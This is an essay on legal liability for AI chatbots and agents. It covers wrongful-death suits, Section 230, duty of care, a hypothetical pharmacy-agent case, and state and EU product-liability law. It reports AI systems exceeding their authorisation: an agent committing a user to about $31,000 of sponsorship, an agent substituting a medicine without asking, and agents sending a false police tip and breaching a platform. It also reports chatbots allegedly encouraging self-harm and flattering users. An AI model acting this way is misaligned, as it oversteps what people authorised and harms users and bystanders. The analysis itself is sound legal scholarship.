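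Other rulings have been procedural. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over the killing of Suzanne Adams, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, brought that suit, while her own estate is suing in a California state court. Courthouse News reports that Seeborg accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" on when a federal court should give way to a state court. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

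A San Francisco judge issued an order that kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and gave his chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The judge acted before any physical injury. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before the woman sued and said it did so when it first learned of the situation.

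No court appears to have ruled yet on the merits of *Raine* or *Gavalas*. The closest guide to how a jury might react is a social media case. A Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict against Meta and Google in favour of a woman whose mental health suffered after what she describes as a childhood addiction to their platforms, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. A chatbot company could still argue that its case is different because its own model writes the replies at issue, which may bring the claim closer to one about content.

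### Obstacles to a claim over words

Courts have rejected many similar claims on free speech grounds. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a policy research group, finds ample precedent for dismissing suits that blame media companies for a suicide or a killing. Plaintiffs therefore challenge the chatbot's design rather than its words, arguing that the product should have checked the user's age, ended a dangerous role-play or flattered the user less.

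**Immunity for third-party content** comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum when a user posts dangerous advice. This immunity fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own model composes the reply. A company might argue that the model only recombines what others have written, or that a user designed the character. The second argument is stronger on an app like Character.AI, where users can create and share characters.

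**Duty of care** is the legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming someone. Florida law normally imposes a duty to prevent a person's suicide only on someone who has taken custody of that person, such as a hospital. Conway instead found a basis for a duty in the allegation that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. A duty to warn other people about a dangerous user goes further. California courts have imposed one on psychotherapists since the 1970s, but therapists treat patients individually, while a chatbot company has millions of users. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI denies that it had any such duty. The widow suing it has replied that the First Amendment cannot protect its conduct either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

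The last obstacle is the **intervening cause**, a later act by someone else that may break the link between a defendant's conduct and an injury. Courts have often treated suicide this way, and a shooting is an even clearer example of someone else's act. Plaintiffs answer that an act doesn't break the link if the defendant should have expected it. In *Raine*, OpenAI's own instructions for conversations about suicide lend some support to this argument. But even if a company should have expected some users to act on dangerous replies, the plaintiff still has to show that the replies made a difference to this person.

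### How plaintiffs frame their claims

Plaintiffs who claim a design defect usually compare the product with a safer version the company could have built, as those in *Raine* do. Failure to warn is easier to plead but can be harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that a warning could have changed what happened. In Florida, the claim fails if the person ignored existing warnings or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. A warning would probably help least in a case like *Gavalas*, where the user allegedly trusted the chatbot more than the people around him.

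Some plaintiffs, including Bowen Wan's parents, also argue that a chatbot practised medicine without a licence. This argument appeals to them because breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. It is hard to make because books and websites also give medical information without a licence, but a schedule for stopping one woman's epilepsy drug looks much more like treatment than a general article does. The argument is easier to make against chatbots that present themselves as professionals, though Conway noted that Garcia never alleged that her son believed the app's "therapist" characters had licences.

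State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument over causation by suing for deception, because a state can generally win such a case without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Eight of them sued for deception in October. Florida sued earlier, and its complaint could guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers, according to *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026). Kentucky is suing Character Technologies over chatbots that allegedly told users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour in a test reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. That test is weak evidence against allegations about 2025, because the company has since added safety measures.

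### When an agent does the act

Most of these obstacles are smaller when a model acts through a tool. Deleting a record or ordering a tablet is conduct, so free speech is a poor defence. Section 230 is unlikely to help either, since the complaint is about what the company's software did. The immediate effect of a tool call also doesn't depend on a reader's decision. But free speech can again be a defence if the agent publishes something, as in the article attacking Scott Shambaugh. Someone may also still have to act before anyone is hurt.

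Tracing responsibility also becomes harder. The model's developer, the business that deployed it, the makers of its tools and the user may each have contributed, and none of them may have chosen the harmful step. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to deal with this by asking where the agent departed from the task that a person had authorised. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who analysed how people plan together, but it relies on existing law for the rules:

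| Type of interaction | Who makes the choices | Law that Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn |
| Collaborative planning | A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the AI recommends and a person carries it out | Rules on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
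| Autonomous drift | The agent changes course without checking | Rules on employees who abandon their work for their own purposes, and strict product liability |

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He had authorised it to contact people, but not to commit him to that payment. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

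An employer usually doesn't have to pay for harm that an employee causes on a purely personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic, but the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent, by contrast, has no money and can't be sued because it is not a legal person. If the law excuses the user, the victim gets nothing unless the developer or the deploying business pays, which is why Yao adds strict product liability.

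Yao also treats the chatbot in *Garcia* as a case of drift. That seems doubtful, because a companion chatbot has no defined task to depart from, and the alleged harm came from text. Ordinary product law probably fits the case better.

### A worked example

Suppose an online pharmacy uses a developer's model to run its ordering agent. A woman asks the agent to reorder her father's usual tablets, but they are out of stock. The agent orders a substitute that contains an ingredient he is allergic to. He takes it and spends a week in hospital.

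On Yao's account, the daughter and the agent were planning together until the agent changed the product without asking. The log would show when that happened, but it wouldn't settle who should pay. That depends on further facts:

| What the evidence shows | Who is most likely to be liable |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy knew about the allergy but didn't give the agent access to that record | The pharmacy |
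| The agent had the record and an instruction to ask before substituting, and ignored both | The developer, and the pharmacy if a simple rule in its software could have blocked the order |
| The developer had told businesses not to let the model order medicines | The pharmacy |
| The daughter knew about the allergy, saw the new ingredient and approved the order | The daughter, at least in part |

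The father swallowed the tablet himself, but a court is unlikely to treat that as an intervening cause. Pharmacies send people tablets to take, and he had no reason to expect a different one. If he had read a clear allergy warning on the box, his share of the fault would be larger.

Suppose a court sets the damages at $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the pharmacy, 30% to the developer and 10% to the daughter. If the developer is bankrupt, the father may lose the developer's $30,000 share. Under a rule called joint and several liability, though, he could collect the full $100,000 from the pharmacy, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. American states differ on when that rule applies, so how much he recovers could depend on the state.

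Yao's approach does reasonably well here, because it identifies the unapproved substitution as the turning point. But its main source of evidence, the interaction log, wouldn't include an important fact from the first row of the table, the allergy record that the pharmacy never passed on. The companies also hold the logs, and Anthropic says it can't always link separate requests from a business customer. Yao would require agents to keep records suitable for an investigation, check the limits on a task, confirm that a plan still matches what the user wants, and disclose uncertainty. The confirmation step would have helped the father most, as long as the daughter read it.

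Another difficulty is that negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and neither the developer nor the pharmacy could have predicted this particular order. Some scholars answer that courts should ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. A pharmacy can foresee that an agent will sometimes order the wrong medicine. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty but points out that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

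In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate theory if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $1 million on checks that prevent $5 million of injuries. Another $2 million of injuries remain, and preventing them would cost $10 million. The company has probably taken reasonable care even if it doesn't spend the $10 million, so under negligence law the victims bear the remaining $2 million. Strict liability would make the company pay, and the company could spread the cost among its customers. That seems fairer when the victims never chose to use the agent, but it could also make some useful agents too expensive to offer, especially for small companies.

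### California's statute and the suits over agents

California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Neither company in the pharmacy example could use that defence, but each could still argue that it took proper care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault. The statute doesn't set out how to divide responsibility. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

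The state has also sued OpenAI over alleged risks to the public from its AI agents, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *California sues OpenAI over alleged risks to the public*. Public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law suit this kind of government case better than negligence does. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as safety. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under either, the state can ask a court to stop a practice before an agent injures anyone. It is harder to show that testing or selling agents creates a serious enough risk, because the known incidents have involved no bodily injury.

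Four nonprofits filed a separate suit on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the breach of an outside platform by OpenAI's agents, and several other incidents. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the state, to have lost money or property. Iowa has brought its own claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

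### Chatbot laws

State legislatures have concentrated on chatbots' effects on users, especially children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states this year. It says 16 were signed into law, but elsewhere it says 16 states had passed such laws by the end of July, which may be a different count. Most aim to prevent dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the bills that passed contain specific rules for minors. One reason for the focus on minors is a White House order that discourages burdensome state AI laws but exempts child safety.

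California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. For users they know to be minors, they must add reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

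Such rules would have had mixed effects in the cases above. ChatGPT had already given Adam Raine crisis resources many times, and Google says Gemini had already told Jonathan Gavalas it was AI. JCOTS recommends addressing features such as sycophancy and designs that prolong conversations, which are closer to the families' complaints. It also sees little point in separate rules for "companion" chatbots, because people use general-purpose chatbots for companionship too.

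EPIC, a US privacy organisation, and two other groups have published a model bill that treats chatbots as products. It sets liability standards for injuries and requires safeguards against chatbots posing as qualified sources of medical, legal or financial advice. If a state adopted it, plaintiffs there would no longer have to establish that a chatbot is a product, a question that took up much of *Garcia*. Companies could still make the free-speech argument, because a state law can't override the First Amendment.

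### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't help people injured by earlier versions of ChatGPT or Gemini. Liability is strict, which means an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless.

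Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could cover a user whose doctor diagnoses serious depression but presumably not one who was upset for an evening. The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. People harmed by agents might benefit most from these evidence rules, since they often have no access to the logs.

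It is less clear how the directive will apply to bad advice, because its preamble excludes information as such. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper column was not a defective product, even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author had meant minutes. A chatbot company could compare its model's advice to that column. A claimant could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while a chatbot's function is to produce replies. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the point.

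The user's own act also matters in Europe. A company can't reduce its liability merely because a third party contributed to the harm, but a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault.

### Chilled speech and lost benefits

The *Garcia* defendants warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry if chatbots had no First Amendment protection, according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. The worry is that companies will suppress lawful and useful answers to avoid being sued. The free-speech group FIRE, in its write-up *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis of the issue cursory.

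Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that Conway should have asked whose speech it was. He is probably right about the definition, but a court could accept that a chatbot's replies are speech and still hold a company liable for some of them. Fraud, defamation and negligent medical advice also consist of words, and the law allows claims over all three.

He also calls the line between an app's design and its content illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is strong against claims about a chatbot's personality but weaker against claims about age checks or alerts to parents, which a court can assess without judging the ideas in any conversation. Goldman wrote in 2025 that the First Amendment ruled out compulsory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". The Supreme Court then upheld a Texas law requiring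 them for pornographic websites. That decision doesn't settle whether the law can require them for chatbots, which people mostly use for other things, but the First Amendment no longer rules out all compulsory age checks online.

His concern about suppliers applies to agents as well. If a company that licenses a model is strictly liable for everything others build with it, it may stop licensing the model, which would hurt small developers most. Limiting liability to faults in the model itself, or to dangerous uses the supplier knew about, would reduce that risk.

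The more serious objection is that liability could deprive people of a chatbot's benefits, because a company pays for the harm its chatbot does but gets no credit in court for the harm it prevents. A company that had to pay for every death linked to its chatbot might stop it from discussing suicide, even if the chatbot prevented far more suicides than it contributed to. A design-defect rule that covers only deaths from fixable faults gives the company a reason to fix those faults and keep the service. But juries will meet the families of people who died without meeting anyone the chatbot helped, so their verdicts may not follow that rule closely.

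JCOTS finds little scientific evidence that particular design features cause these harms across the population, yet it recommends acting now, partly because voluntary promises by social media companies achieved little. Its case is strongest for compulsory safety testing and incident reports, which would provide some of the missing evidence. Restrictions on what chatbots may discuss could do more damage than these requirements if they are wrong.

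The objection about speech is much weaker against requiring a person's approval before an agent acts. If a law required a person to approve a police tip before an agent submitted it, anyone who wanted to send the tip could still do so.
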